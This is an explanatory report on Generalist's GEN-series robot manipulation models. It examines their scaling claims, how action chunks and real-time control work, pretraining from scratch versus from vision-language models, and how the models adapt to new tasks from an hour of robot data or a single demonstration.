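*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin et al., 2024) reports a case in which the policy with the lower prediction error performed worse on the robot. The researchers fine-tuned the vision part of a water-pouring policy in two ways, once by updating all of its weights and once with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. LoRA had the lower prediction error, 0.0049 against 0.006, but scored 0.72 on the robot, against 0.90 for full fine-tuning. In another of their experiments, prediction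 error tracked robot scores almost perfectly. They saw no pattern in the exceptions and decided to use prediction error mainly to spot policies with obvious problems.

A single average can also hide which parts of a movement improved. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) increased the amount of human data a hundredfold while keeping the amount of robot data fixed. On recordings from a real robot, the error in wrist position fell by about a fifth, but the errors in wrist rotation and in the fingertips didn't fall consistently. In simulation, one type of model's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, a difference that chance could explain with 240 attempts per model. Generalist's data hands record the gripper's movement more directly than a head-mounted camera does, so Generalist's data may teach rotation better, but the GEN-0 post doesn't report errors for separate parts of the movement.

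Prediction error is still useful for comparing versions of the same model. Zheng and colleagues found that it closely tracked robot performance as they added data, and Generalist's blind tests are consistent with this. Prediction error is less reliable for comparing models trained by different methods, as GEN-0 and GEN-1 were.

### Was GEN-0 the first?

Lin and colleagues published power laws for real robots in October 2024, more than a year before GEN-0, so Generalist's claim in its GEN-1 post that GEN-0 showed "for the first time that scaling laws exist in robotics" is too broad. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and tested their policies in more than 15,000 attempts. In November 2024, *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) reported that imitation learning follows the same types of power law as language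 modelling. Sartor and Thompson's review covered 26 papers that had tested robot models with different amounts of data.

Lin and colleagues trained each policy on one task, with a few thousand demonstrations at most, whereas Generalist pretrained on up to 270,000 hours of varied activity and showed that the benefits lasted through post-training on many tasks. Generalist was probably the first to publish a scaling law for robot pretraining on a comparable scale. Two months after GEN-0, however, *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* described its own results as the "first empirical evidence" of favourable scaling in real-world robot learning. In October 2026, *RoboJEPA* still called scaling laws in robotics "largely an open question".

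In earlier work, Lin and colleagues found that policies improved predictably with the number of different places and objects in the training data, while extra demonstrations in the same places with the same objects soon stopped helping. Generalist's dataset grew in both volume and variety as the company sent its devices to more homes and workplaces. The formula for GEN-0's curve counts only the number of movement sequences, so it might not hold if the company recorded the same people in the same places for longer.

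### GEN-1 came without a new curve

Generalist's training system for GEN-0 could process 6.85 years of recordings a day, or about 60,000 hours. At that speed, one pass through all 270,000 hours would take 4.5 days. Generalist was collecting 10,000 hours a week, so the system could process recordings about 40 times as fast as people made them, although the company declared in the GEN-0 post that robotics was "no longer limited by data".

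For GEN-1, Generalist used more data, more computing power and better algorithms, but it published no new scaling curve and didn't measure the effect of each change separately. The extra data probably explains only a small part of the improvement. With the exponents in the table, going from 270,000 to 500,000 hours would reduce prediction error by 6% to 27%. On the three tasks with published success rates, the average failure rate fell from 36% to 1%. That drop is far larger than you'd expect from the scaling law, although a small improvement in prediction can sometimes decide whether a task succeeds.

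Generalist reported in August 2026 that GEN-1.5's prediction error was still falling after more than eight months of pretraining. But the company had changed the architecture and algorithms during that time, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from data.

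## How does the model turn what it senses into movement?

While folding one box, a robot running GEN-1 repeatedly observes the scene, computes a short sequence of motor commands and carries out some of them. The model's inputs are camera images, joint positions and sometimes an instruction in words.

How much each input matters depends on the job. In *StarVLA-α* (2026), a study of a deliberately simple vision-language-action model (VLA), adding joint positions raised the success rate on simulated two-armed tasks from 50.3% to 60.8% with the smallest of three training sets. With the largest set, it made almost no difference. Instructions matter less when the images already show the goal, as they would for a robot that handles only flat boxes. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that removing instructions from a small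 policy cut its success rate from 95.8% to 9.2% on tasks where the images didn't reveal the goal, but raised it slightly on tasks where they did.

### Ten commands from an old picture

Suppose the arms need a command every 10 milliseconds and the model takes 100 milliseconds to turn an image into commands. Ten commands fall due while it computes:

$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\delta}{\Delta t} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{100}{10} \right\rfloor = 10$$

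Here $\delta$ is the computing time and $\Delta t$ is the time between commands. Those ten commands must already be in a queue, and the model computed them from an earlier image. If a flap springs up just after the camera takes a picture, the arms keep following the old plan.

Delays of this size occur in practice. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that Physical Intelligence's π0 model took 46 milliseconds on a fast graphics card just to process its inputs, while its robot needed a command every 20 milliseconds. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, took 321 milliseconds even after other researchers had optimised it for speed. Running the model on a separate computer adds network delay.

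Most policies therefore output an *action chunk*, a sequence of commands covering perhaps a second. The simplest way to use one is to carry out half of it, stop, and wait for the next. With the roughly 90-millisecond delay in Black and colleagues' lab, a robot that moved for half a second between stops would stand still about 15% of the time. The stops also change the motion, which puts the robot in situations that the policy's training data didn't contain.

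Computing the next chunk during the movement removes the stops, but the new chunk may conflict with the old one. For example, the old chunk may steer the hand to the left of a mug and the new one to the right. Switching between them halfway jerks the arm, and averaging them sends the hand into the mug. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that consecutive chunks can also disagree when the robot waits for each one, though computing during the movement makes this worse. Longer chunks mean fewer switches, but the robot reacts later to changes.

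### How a chunk takes shape

Consecutive chunks can disagree because many policies build them from random numbers, using a method called *flow matching*. During training, the computer mixes a recorded movement $a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$a^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau a$$

As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure noise to the recorded movement. The network learns to predict the direction of this change, $a - \varepsilon$. If the recorded movement is 4 centimetres and the noise is −1, the halfway mixture is 1.5 and the network should predict 5. Moving in that direction for the remaining half gives $1.5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 4$.

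On a robot there is no recorded movement to aim for. The policy starts from fresh noise and takes $n$ small steps in the direction $v$ that the network predicts from the observation $o$:

$$A^{\tau + 1/n} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{n}\,v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)$$

Black and colleagues used five steps. Different noise can produce different reasonable movements, so a policy can move the robot toward one side of the mug instead of the middle. But the next chunk starts from new noise and may move the robot toward the other side.

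*Real-time chunking* deals with the delay while the model computes by filling in the next chunk of commands as if it were a picture with a missing part. Suppose a chunk has 50 commands, the model starts a new chunk every 25 commands, and the robot carries out 10 commands from the old chunk while the new one is computed. The method fixes the first 10 commands of the new chunk to match those 10. The next 15 also overlap with the old chunk, but the robot hasn't carried them out yet, so the method only pulls them towards the old values, with a weight that falls from 0.85 for the eleventh command to almost zero for the twenty-fifth. The last 25 are new. The new chunk therefore continues the movement under way and can still respond to the latest image.

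The researchers tested this on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in an Ethernet cable, with extra delays of up to 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking completed the tasks at the same rate regardless of the delay, while the robot that stopped to wait slowed steadily as the delay grew. At the longer delays, averaging the chunks shook the arms so badly that it triggered their safety stop. Real-time chunking was faster even after the researchers subtracted the waiting time, apparently because the robot made fewer mistakes and needed fewer retries. It takes more computation, about 97 milliseconds per chunk instead of 76. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) moves part of the work into training, where the model learns to continue from commands the robot has already committed to.

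Another approach divides the work between a slow planner and a fast controller. A large model periodically decides what to do next, and a small one turns that decision into movements at high speed. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* describes two versions from Physical Intelligence. In π0.5, a single model predicts a subtask such as "pick up the plate" and then the commands to carry it out, predicting commands more often than subtasks. In Hi Robot, one model plans in plain language and another moves the arms. If the models are separate, as Black and colleagues note, the controller has to stay small to be fast, and the design needs its own training recipe. This can seriously limit work with cardboard, where much of the difficulty is in the movement.

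### What is public about Harmonic Reasoning

Generalist addresses the timing problem with Harmonic Reasoning. In the GEN-0 post, it explains only that it trains its models to think and act at the same time. In the fullest description, quoted in the newsletter, Generalist refers to an interplay between "asynchronous, continuous-time streams of sensing and acting tokens". According to the newsletter, the company gives no further detail.

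A *token* is one unit of a model's input or output, such as a patch of an image, a joint reading or a piece of a movement. "Asynchronous" suggests that the model doesn't have to wait for a complete set of readings before it acts. A camera might deliver an image every 33 milliseconds and a joint sensor a reading every 10, and each could enter the model when it arrives. "Continuous-time" probably means that the model tracks when something happened instead of counting fixed steps. A model trained this way could learn to allow for the delay when its latest image is 60 milliseconds old.

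This is only one reading of a short phrase. Generalist has published no diagram, training objective or measured delay for Harmonic Reasoning, and no comparison with the same model trained without it. In the launch post, Generalist attributes part of GEN-1's speed to a newer version of Harmonic Reasoning but doesn't describe what changed. Harmonic Reasoning could be a substantial advance on real-time chunking or closely related to it.

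The newsletter contrasts this unified design with Physical Intelligence's approach, in which engineers add a separate action-producing part to a vision-language model. A unified model may coordinate sensing and movement better, but it is harder to modify because engineers can't replace the action part without changing the rest.

### Paged attention, for chatbots and for robots

In the launch post, Generalist also reports "inventing new forms of paged attention to enable real-time inference". *Attention* is the operation that relates each token to earlier ones. For every token, the model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, so it doesn't have to recompute them whenever a new token arrives. This store grows with the length of the input.

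Researchers introduced ordinary paged attention in 2023 to save memory on servers that run language models. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, and if a server reserves one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest possible answer, most of it stays empty. Paged attention divides the memory into small pages of equal size, which can be stored anywhere, and uses a table to record their order. The server adds a page only when an answer needs it and reuses the pages once the answer is complete, so it can handle more conversations at once.

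A robot's video can fill such a store quickly. The image encoder in Chen and colleagues' policy turns one small picture into 256 tokens. At that rate, three cameras each taking ten pictures a second would produce about 230,000 tokens in half a minute. A chat server mainly has to fit in many users, whereas a robot has to handle one continuous stream of observations and meet a deadline every few milliseconds. Pages could help here too, since the system could overwrite the page with the oldest images without moving the rest. But Generalist hasn't explained what is new about its version, or how much time it saves.

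### The nearest thing to a specification

Generalist hasn't published GEN-1's parameter count or architecture. It also hasn't disclosed whether the model uses flow matching, how long one cycle takes or which computer runs it. The mention of paged attention implies that GEN-1 uses attention, but nearly all large language models do, so this reveals very little about its design. The largest GEN-0 in Generalist's published comparison had 7 billion parameters. GEN-1 could have more, but the increases Generalist lists when it describes scaling the model "significantly" are in computing power and data. In November 2026, Generalist's research page listed no technical paper on any of its models.

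GEN-1.5 is somewhat better documented. According to Generalist, it takes in video with 30 seconds of memory, along with language, joint positions and other sensor data, and produces 100 movement commands a second, or one every 10 milliseconds, as in the example above. The model may process new sensor data less often than it issues commands. For example, it could compute five chunks a second with 20 commands in each.

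The 30 seconds of memory let GEN-1.5 hold a demonstration of a task in its input. Memory could also help a robot avoid repeating a grasp that has just failed, but adding more doesn't always improve performance. *StarVLA-α* reports that its model's success rate fell in six of seven tests when the model was given the two previous camera frames. GEN-1.5 comes from a separate pretraining run, so GEN-1 may have a shorter memory or a different command rate.

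### Starting from the web or from nothing

Generalist trained 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch, starting from random numbers. Most of its competitors start with a pretrained vision-language model instead. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (2024), for example, describes a model that learns about objects and words from web data, then uses robot data to learn how to move. The argument for this approach is that recordings of hands at work contain little general knowledge. Generalist's recordings do have text labels, but these describe only manual activities.

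π0 scored more than twice as high as a version without vision-language pretraining. That version was also much smaller, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web knowledge. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, ran a cleaner test. They trained the same policy from random weights and from a pretrained vision-language model, and measured success in simulation.

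| Simulated tasks | Random weights | Pretrained vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Long tabletop tasks, one arm | 66.6% | 92.4% |
| Picking and stacking, one arm | 19.4% | 45.8% |
| Household tasks, humanoid | 20.3% | 49.5% |

The advantage is large, and it remained large with a more powerful component generating the movements. But the policy that started from random weights learned only from the task data, so it resembles Generalist's own from-scratch baseline more than it resembles GEN-1. Both experiments show that pretraining is much better than none, but neither compares web pretraining with pretraining on half a million hours of physical data.

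A better vision-language model also doesn't reliably make a better robot. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned a range of vision-language models into robot policies. The models' earlier training helped, but their general ability was a poor guide to how well they controlled a robot. The weak point was the part that processes images, which needed further training on robot tasks. Even so, vision-language models seem to contain some knowledge that is directly useful for control. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), researchers drew the gripper's axes of movement onto the wrist camera's picture, and models with no pretraining on robot actions could then write workable robot movements as text.

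Physical data also helps. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports that 10,000 hours of robot recordings raised a model's success rate from 57.2% to 93.7% on a harder version of a standard benchmark. The model already succeeded 94.7% of the time on the ordinary version without the recordings, so testing only on that version would have hidden most of the benefit. *HumanScale* (2026) found that video from people's own point of view was better for pretraining than the same amount of robot data, especially for unfamiliar situations. That supports Generalist's decision to record people. But both projects started from models that had already learned from large amounts of video, so they aren't evidence for starting from scratch.

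Training on physical data can also make a model worse if the data doesn't match the job. In *StarVLA-α*, additional training on a large dataset from other robots cut the success rate on humanoid household tasks from 53.8% to 27.8%. Generalist would presumably reply that its dataset is far larger and more varied, and that it collects data with devices that match its grippers.

### Is web knowledge a crutch?

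Generalist sees vision-language training as a "crutch" that robotics can drop once it has enough data of its own. It cites growing evidence that with enough data and computing power, "training from scratch always wins". The language-model experiments on ossification offer some support, but "always" is too strong, because pretraining held back only the smallest models in those experiments.

Another argument for training from scratch is that web knowledge may be lost in the training that follows. *World Action Agent* (2026) notes that teaching a vision-language model to predict actions may weaken its general understanding. Lin and colleagues found that policies did better if their vision-language models had changed only a little during an intermediate round of training. Keeping changes that small is difficult when training on half a million hours of recordings, so Generalist might have lost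 much of a web model's knowledge even if it had started with one.

Starting from scratch also gives Generalist control over the design. A team that adopts a vision-language model inherits an architecture built for answering questions about pictures, where a one-second delay is harmless. Generalist writes that it designed GEN-1's architecture, training and live operation without such inherited decisions. For a robot that needs a command every few milliseconds, this control could matter as much as any difference in the model's knowledge.

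The remaining 1% may matter more than it seems. If GEN-1 had 7 billion parameters, for example, 1% would be 70 million. Chen and colleagues' entire policy has only 49 million, and it succeeded 97.0% of the time on a standard simulated benchmark, level with models more than 60 times its size. It contains no vision-language model, but its image encoder was pretrained on a large collection of images. When an encoder of the same design started from random weights, success fell to 78.1%. A small pretrained part can therefore greatly improve a policy's success rate, at least when the policy has little data of its own. Generalist doesn't explain what GEN-1's 1% consists of. If it is an image encoder, GEN-1 depends more on web data than "from scratch" suggests.

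To settle the dispute, somebody would have to train two copies of a model on the same half million hours of data, one starting from random weights and the other from a vision-language model, and test both on real robots. Generalist may have done this privately, but no such comparison appears to be public. GEN-1's results show that a model can reach 99% success on short, repetitive jobs with almost no parameters taken from another model, but they don't show that starting from a web-pretrained model would have been worse. Those jobs also require little general knowledge. The case for web pretraining is much stronger for tasks like fetching "the charger for the old camera", where the robot has to recognize that kind of charger.

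### Why Generalist rejects both labels

Generalist doesn't call GEN-1 a VLA because it trained the model from scratch. It objects less to "world model", writing only that GEN-1 isn't "just a world model", so GEN-1 could still predict future images as well as movements. The company also writes that people don't necessarily call a rectangle a square, apparently meaning that both labels are too narrow for GEN-1.

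Generalist also objects to organising research around methods. It would rather set a target, such as 99% success with about an hour of robot data, and use whatever methods reach it. It argues that labelling methods encourages researchers to choose between techniques when they could ask how much of each to use. The labels can also stay in use after the conditions that produced them, such as a shortage of robot data, have passed.

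Some evidence suggests that the choice of label matters less than the debate implies. Yuan and colleagues trained a VLA on human and robot data, and it reached 43.8% in simulation. A model that predicts video and actions together reached 45.4% after training on the same data, and chance could easily explain the difference.

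## How does GEN-1 learn a new task from an hour of robot data?

Generalist defines X as the amount of robot data a model may use to learn one task. For GEN-1, X is about an hour. The company's research goal is to keep lowering X while performance rises, until robots can do unfamiliar work with no task data.

GEN-0 took 34 seconds to fold a box. At that speed, an hour of robot data would contain about 106 folds, or fewer if the recording includes fetching new cardboard. That is a fairly ordinary amount of data, since the learned controller in the Industrial Dexterity Benchmark also needed about 100 demonstrations. GEN-1's result is unusual, though, because it folded 99% of boxes correctly, compared with 13% for Generalist's baseline, which was trained from scratch on task data alone.

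### Copying the demonstrations

The pretrained model has learned only from people, so it has to learn from its first robot recordings how a particular pair of arms responds to commands, as well as what to do with the cardboard.

During fine-tuning, a computer takes a small batch of task recordings, measures the model's prediction error $L$ on them and adjusts the weights $W$ to reduce it:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla_W L(W)$$

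The gradient $\nabla_W L$ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the update goes the opposite way, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. Each update is called a *gradient step*, and Generalist says that earlier robot models typically took tens of thousands of them to learn a task. In some tests, GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the steps and a tenth of the task data. The tests only measured when GEN-1 did as well as GEN-0, so they don't show that GEN-0 could have reached 99% with ten hours of data.

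Engineers can also use fine-tuning to fix one part of a task. Barry told Automated about a robot that couldn't quite push a hose into its foam pad because the demonstrations lacked one extra action. He spent about two hours repeating just that action, then trained a model overnight, and the robot did it the next day.

A model that learns by copying also learns mistakes, because its prediction error is just as low when it copies a fumbled grasp as when it copies a good one. As a result, some of Generalist's robots learned to miss an object before picking it up.

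### Practice and human guidance

Reinforcement learning can correct this, because it takes the outcome into account. The robot tries the task with its fine-tuned policy, somebody or something scores the attempts, and training makes the movements that led to better results more likely. A standard version changes the weights in this direction:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_W \log \pi_W(a_t \mid o_t)\Big]$$

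Here $\pi_W(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy chooses movement $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. The *advantage* $A_t$ is how much better the outcome was than expected. Suppose a good box scores 1, a spoiled box scores 0, and the policy succeeds 80% of the time. The expected score at the start of an attempt is then 0.8, so a success has an advantage of 0.2 and a failure has an advantage of −0.8. Training slightly reinforces the robot's movements in successful attempts and strongly discourages those in failed ones.

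The last few percentage points are the hardest to gain this way. At a 99% success rate, a success has an advantage of only 0.01, and an hour of practice at GEN-1's full speed includes about three failures. Engineers can help the policy learn more from each attempt by also scoring its speed or its intermediate stages. The policy then learns something even from a box that came out right but took 15 seconds.

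Physical Intelligence also used reinforcement learning to train π\*0.6. The company relies heavily on experience from real robots, according to *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Sequoia Capital's interview with two Physical Intelligence researchers.

Generalist also lists "multimodal human guidance" among GEN-1's innovations. This probably means that people steer the model in more than one way, perhaps with spoken instructions and corrections during a run. The operator who controlled the speed of Dexmal's robot with a throttle gave similar guidance. The table shows how little Generalist has disclosed about each stage.

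| Stage | Published for GEN-1 | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | More than 500,000 hours of human recordings | Computing power, number of steps |
| Task demonstrations | About an hour of robot data per task | How the robot moved during recording, amount of human data for the task |
| Fine-tuning | A tenth of GEN-0's steps in some tests | Number of steps |
| Reinforcement learning | Contributed to the robot's speed | Scoring, algorithm, amount of practice |
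| Human guidance | The name | What people do |

Another team therefore couldn't repeat GEN-1's training from the public information. That information also doesn't show how well GEN-1 performed before it began to practise, so the team couldn't tell how much of the 99% success rate comes from demonstrations alone.

### What the hour counts

The hour includes only robot data, so it excludes any time people spent recording themselves folding the same type of box with data hands.

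Such recordings can take much longer to collect than the robot data. Castellanos told Mitchell that, for the new tools Generalist showed in July 2026, staff recorded between 2 and 80 hours of human data per task in the company's own offices. They trained a model on these recordings, ran it on a robot and then collected between 4 and about 80 minutes of robot data. Eighty hours is two working weeks for one person, which is still cheap because the person doesn't need a robot, but a customer who hears "one hour" would probably not expect it.

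The six jobs from April may have needed less human data, because they used Generalist's standard grippers, which the model was already well trained on. Generalist doesn't say how much human data they needed. Barry doesn't specify whether he used data hands for his two hours with the hose. If he did, that time also wouldn't count toward the hour of robot data.

It is unclear whether the hour includes practice runs. Generalist writes that it built each result with "only approximately one hour of robot data", which, taken literally, includes everything the robots recorded for training. An hour could cover both demonstrations and practice, since Physical Intelligence's cable-plugging robot needed only 15 minutes of practice data. But Generalist might have meant only the demonstrations and not counted the practice data.

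For the tape dispenser, Castellanos said she collected "about 50 perfect episodes" on the robot, which came to four minutes, or about five seconds each. "Perfect" suggests that she left out the flawed ones. If Generalist counted the same way in April, the robots may have worked for several hours to produce one hour of usable data.

Her account also leaves it unclear whether those 50 episodes were human demonstrations or the robot's own practice. She described running the model on the robot and then collecting more data, so the robot may have produced the episodes itself. If it did, training on its successful attempts would be a simple form of learning from experience.

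The total time matters more to a customer than the label, because practice occupies a robot, uses up cardboard and needs someone to reset the scene. In the cable experiment, the session lasted eight times as long as the data it produced.

### A new robot in a few days

Generalist's preparations for the GTC conference in March 2026 show how long adaptation took, though with GEN-0 rather than GEN-1. About a month before the conference, Generalist agreed to demonstrate phone packing on a robot it had never seen. The robot was doing the task two days after it arrived at the Boston office. Staff then shipped it to their other office, near San Francisco, where it packed its first box within a day of arriving. They had three full working days there before the robot went to the exhibition hall, where Generalist reports that it performed identically.

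This is fast, especially since some of that time went to setting up the hardware. But Generalist had already tested GEN-0 on a similar phone-packing job, and one of its early models had run on an older Universal Robots arm. The few days are therefore better evidence of how quickly GEN-0 adapted to an unfamiliar robot than of how quickly it learned an unfamiliar job. Generalist doesn't say how much data it collected for the demonstration.

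The robot's success in the hall suggests that a customer wouldn't need a new hour of data for every room. Barry told Automated that tasks carry over between Generalist's two offices with no additional data. Barry also said that when staff switched off the lights for a visitor, the robot carried on as before. But Barry was describing demonstrations, and nobody has published success counts for the same GEN-1 task at several sites.

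### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

With the July tools, Generalist also measured adaptation inside the model. Fine-tuning changed the weights by 2.5% to 11.4%, which the company took as a sign of how unfamiliar each tool was. The percentage compares the size of the change, $\Delta W$, with the size of the pretrained weights, $W_0$:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W_0 \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared values.

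The same percentage can describe very different changes. If all the pretrained weights were the same size, 2.5% could mean that every weight changed by 2.5%, or that one weight in 1,600 changed by its full value while the others stayed the same ($\sqrt{1/1600} = 0.025$). Generalist therefore also broke the change down by the parts of the network that process sensor data, carry out Harmonic Reasoning and produce movements. This breakdown is more useful than the total, and the company used it to trace the whisk's difficulty to the camera images.

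By the same measure, ten gradient steps on a new task changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%. Each of the July tools changed GEN-1's weights at least 16 times as much. Generalist suggests that such a small change slightly reconfigures knowledge the model already has and adds little new knowledge.

The small change in the weights is expected, because ten training steps usually can't move them far, whatever the model had learned before. But the model then succeeded at the new tasks 83% of the time. It would be unlikely to learn to twist a lid from ten small updates if it had learned nothing about the skill beforehand.

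Generalist also found that each task moved the weights in a different direction. This is weak evidence that the model learned more about the task than about the robot during these steps. What it learns about the robot should be much the same each time, which would move the weights in similar directions. But in a space with billions of dimensions, even random changes nearly always point in different directions.

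### One demonstration and no training

While GEN-1.5 was still in pretraining, Generalist's researchers gradually reduced the number of fine-tuning steps they gave it for a new task, from hundreds to tens and finally to one. They then tried no fine-tuning at all, putting one demonstration into the model's input and letting the robot attempt the task straight away. This is *in-context learning*, in which the model picks up a task from an example in its input while its weights stay the same.

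A demonstration takes up 3 to 12 of the 30 seconds in the model's input, and the robot's own latest observations fill the rest. Each demonstration includes movements and sensor data. Generalist records it with a pair of handheld grippers or takes it from an earlier run by the robot. An operator then uses a screen to drag the recording into the model's input. In one live video, the robot learns to unzip a pencil pouch this way, then to take money out of it.

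| Data for the new task | Gradient steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 0 | 59%, average of ten tasks |
| One minute | 1 | 66.5%, one task |
| Five minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83%, average of ten tasks |

The averages have standard deviations of 10 and 9 percentage points. If these describe the spread between tasks, most tasks had a one-shot success rate of roughly 50% to 70%, so the average isn't due to a couple of easy ones. The middle row comes from a single task, so it doesn't show how much one step adds in general. Generalist didn't tune the training settings for these tests and found that larger batches and higher learning rates improved the one-step result.

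In some cases, giving the model one demonstration in its input worked better than training it on the same data for one to five gradient steps. So few steps store little of the demonstration in the weights, but when the whole demonstration is in the input, the model can use any part of it throughout the task.

But the robot loses the skill when the demonstration is removed from the input. Harvey (2026) points out in *Watch Once, Learn Fast* that only the few-step method makes a lasting change to the model. If a factory loaded the same demonstration every morning, the robot still wouldn't get better at the task from day to day.

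Generalist compares these results to GPT-3's, which averaged roughly 45% on a range of language tasks after one example and up to about 65% after around 100. But GPT-3 received all its examples in its input, while GEN-1.5 reached 83% by having its weights changed, so the 83% isn't equivalent to GPT-3's 65%. Fifty demonstrations of six seconds each would be too long to fit in a 30-second input.

### Why 59% isn't a step back from 99%

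GEN-1's 99% and GEN-1.5's 59% scores come from different tests. GEN-1 folded whole boxes, packed phones and serviced vacuums after an hour of robot data and an unknown amount of practice. GEN-1.5 made short, single movements, such as opening a zipper or twisting the lid off a jar, after seconds or minutes of data. Generalist hasn't published scores for both models on the same task.

Longer tasks give a robot more chances to fail. If folding a box took five actions, each as hard as opening a zipper, a robot that succeeded at each action 83% of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes would finish 39% of boxes ($0.83^5 \approx 0.39$). At 59% per action, it would finish 7%. The gap between GEN-1.5's 83% and GEN-1's 99% is therefore larger than it looks, at least for a robot with only five minutes of training data.

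GEN-1's test measured how well a robot could do a job after engineers had trained it, while GEN-1.5's measured how soon a robot could do anything useful. GEN-1.5's low success rates therefore don't mean it is a worse model. Generalist presents a single demonstration as a quick way to teach a robot a basic skill, which engineers can then refine with training. It acknowledges that skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than fine-tuned ones. Generalist hasn't reported whether GEN-1.5 needs less than an hour of robot data to fold boxes with a 99% success rate.

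### Two demonstrations, a simulator and bare hands

Operators can also include demonstrations of two different tasks in the same input. In Generalist's example, separate recordings show someone unzipping a pouch and someone taking money out. The robot does both in sequence and adds movements that are in neither recording, such as repositioning the pouch between the two tasks. An engineer could in principle assemble a longer job from a library of short demonstrations.

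The 30-second input limits how long such a job can be, because two 12-second demonstrations leave only six seconds for what the robot itself has just seen and done. Each added part also makes the job more likely to fail. If each of two parts succeeded 59% of the time, both would succeed about 35% of the time.

The demonstration can also come from a simulator, where a person, a hand-written program or a trained policy moves a virtual robot. GEN-1.5's pretraining included no simulated data, but the real robot could copy such demonstrations for some of the tasks, even though its hands and the objects' sizes and positions differed from those in the simulation. Engineers normally train a policy on many simulated attempts at a task before they try it on a real robot, whereas GEN-1.5 had no training on the task. An engineer could simulate opening a jar and use that to prompt a real robot, without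 recording anything in the real world.

In some cases, a person can do the task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot then does it. These demonstrations should be harder to learn from, since the images show fingers instead of a gripper and come with no record of gripper movements. Generalist's videos show that combined, simulated and bare-handed demonstrations can each work, but the company gives no success rates for them.

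### Why would a model learn this by itself?

Generalist pretrained GEN-1.5 on continuous stretches of recordings, picked at random, and didn't train it to follow demonstrations. An operator now gives the model a finished example followed by a sudden jump to a different scene, a sequence that never appeared in its training.

Generalist offers two possible explanations, both borrowed from research on language models, for how ordinary manual work could have given the model practice at using a recent example. One is that manual work is "bursty", meaning that a rare action, such as opening an unusual kind of jar, often happens several times in a short period. The model has had too few of these jars in its training data to predict how they open from training alone, so it can predict the next movement better by using the previous jar as an example. The other explanation is that work often goes in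 cycles. Somebody who has just tightened one screw will probably tighten the next, and the model may have learned to recognize such a pattern and continue it.

Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, also thinks repetition may be important, according to Wallstreetcn's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. He adds that recordings of people making mistakes and recovering may explain the robot's own recoveries.

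In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) provide some independent evidence on what makes demonstrations useful. They trained a small policy on up to 2,000 drawing tasks, then gave it a single demonstration of a new drawing. The variety of tasks in training mattered more than the number of demonstrations for each. With enough variety, the error on new drawings was 80.7% lower than for a policy given only a picture of the finished drawing.

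Another experiment tested what happens when there is too little variety in training. A laundry policy learned just three folds, and a demonstration showed it which one to do. When shown the bottom-up fold, the policy succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts. It folded the right arm of the shirt instead in six attempts and mixed up two folds in the other four. A policy that received the instruction in words succeeded in all 25 attempts. The first policy could fold, but it hadn't learned to tell from the demonstration which fold to do.

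Patel and colleagues also found that, as their policy worked, it attended to the part of the demonstration that matched its own progress, so the demonstration served as a series of small goals. The policy drew less accurately when they removed the movements and left only the images, or when they kept less than one image per second.

These experiments make it plausible that the variety in Generalist's half million hours matters. They don't explain why the ability appeared without special training, because Patel and colleagues did train for it, always giving their policy one demonstration of a task and having it predict the movements in another. Skild AI, a competitor of Generalist, also trains its model to follow demonstrations. A more direct test of Generalist's explanations would be to pretrain one model on ordinary recordings and another on recordings with the repetitions cut out. If only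 the first could learn from a demonstration, repetition would be the likely cause. No one seems to have published such a test.

The ten tasks may also have been partly familiar to the model. Generalist says it didn't deliberately put them in the pretraining data, but half a million hours of ordinary work must include plenty of zippers and jars. Fan cautions that one-shot learning may depend on how close a task is to what the model was trained on, and Generalist itself calls the process closer to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". If so, the robot mostly uses the demonstration to select among skills it already has, and three seconds could be enough for that. A demonstration would help less with a movement that hardly anyone in the recordings had made.

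### What earlier robots could do after one example

Generalist traces the idea of robots copying demonstrations back to the 1954 patent for Unimate, an early industrial robot that workers taught by guiding it, and to a 1970 demonstration at MIT. The modern version dates from *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017), which described a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid o, d)$ that chooses an action $a$ from the current observation $o$ and a demonstration $d$. *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning* (2017) instead trained a model specifically to adapt to a new task by updating its weights on a single demonstration. GEN-1.5 does something similar to both, although its training wasn't designed for either method.

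The new tasks in this research were often similar to the old ones. *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that earlier studies had tested robots on variations of a single task, such as the 16 ways to put one of four objects into one of four bins. In *SQUIRL* (2020), a robot trained on 117 versions of a pouring task, and a new version could be just a new arrangement of the containers.

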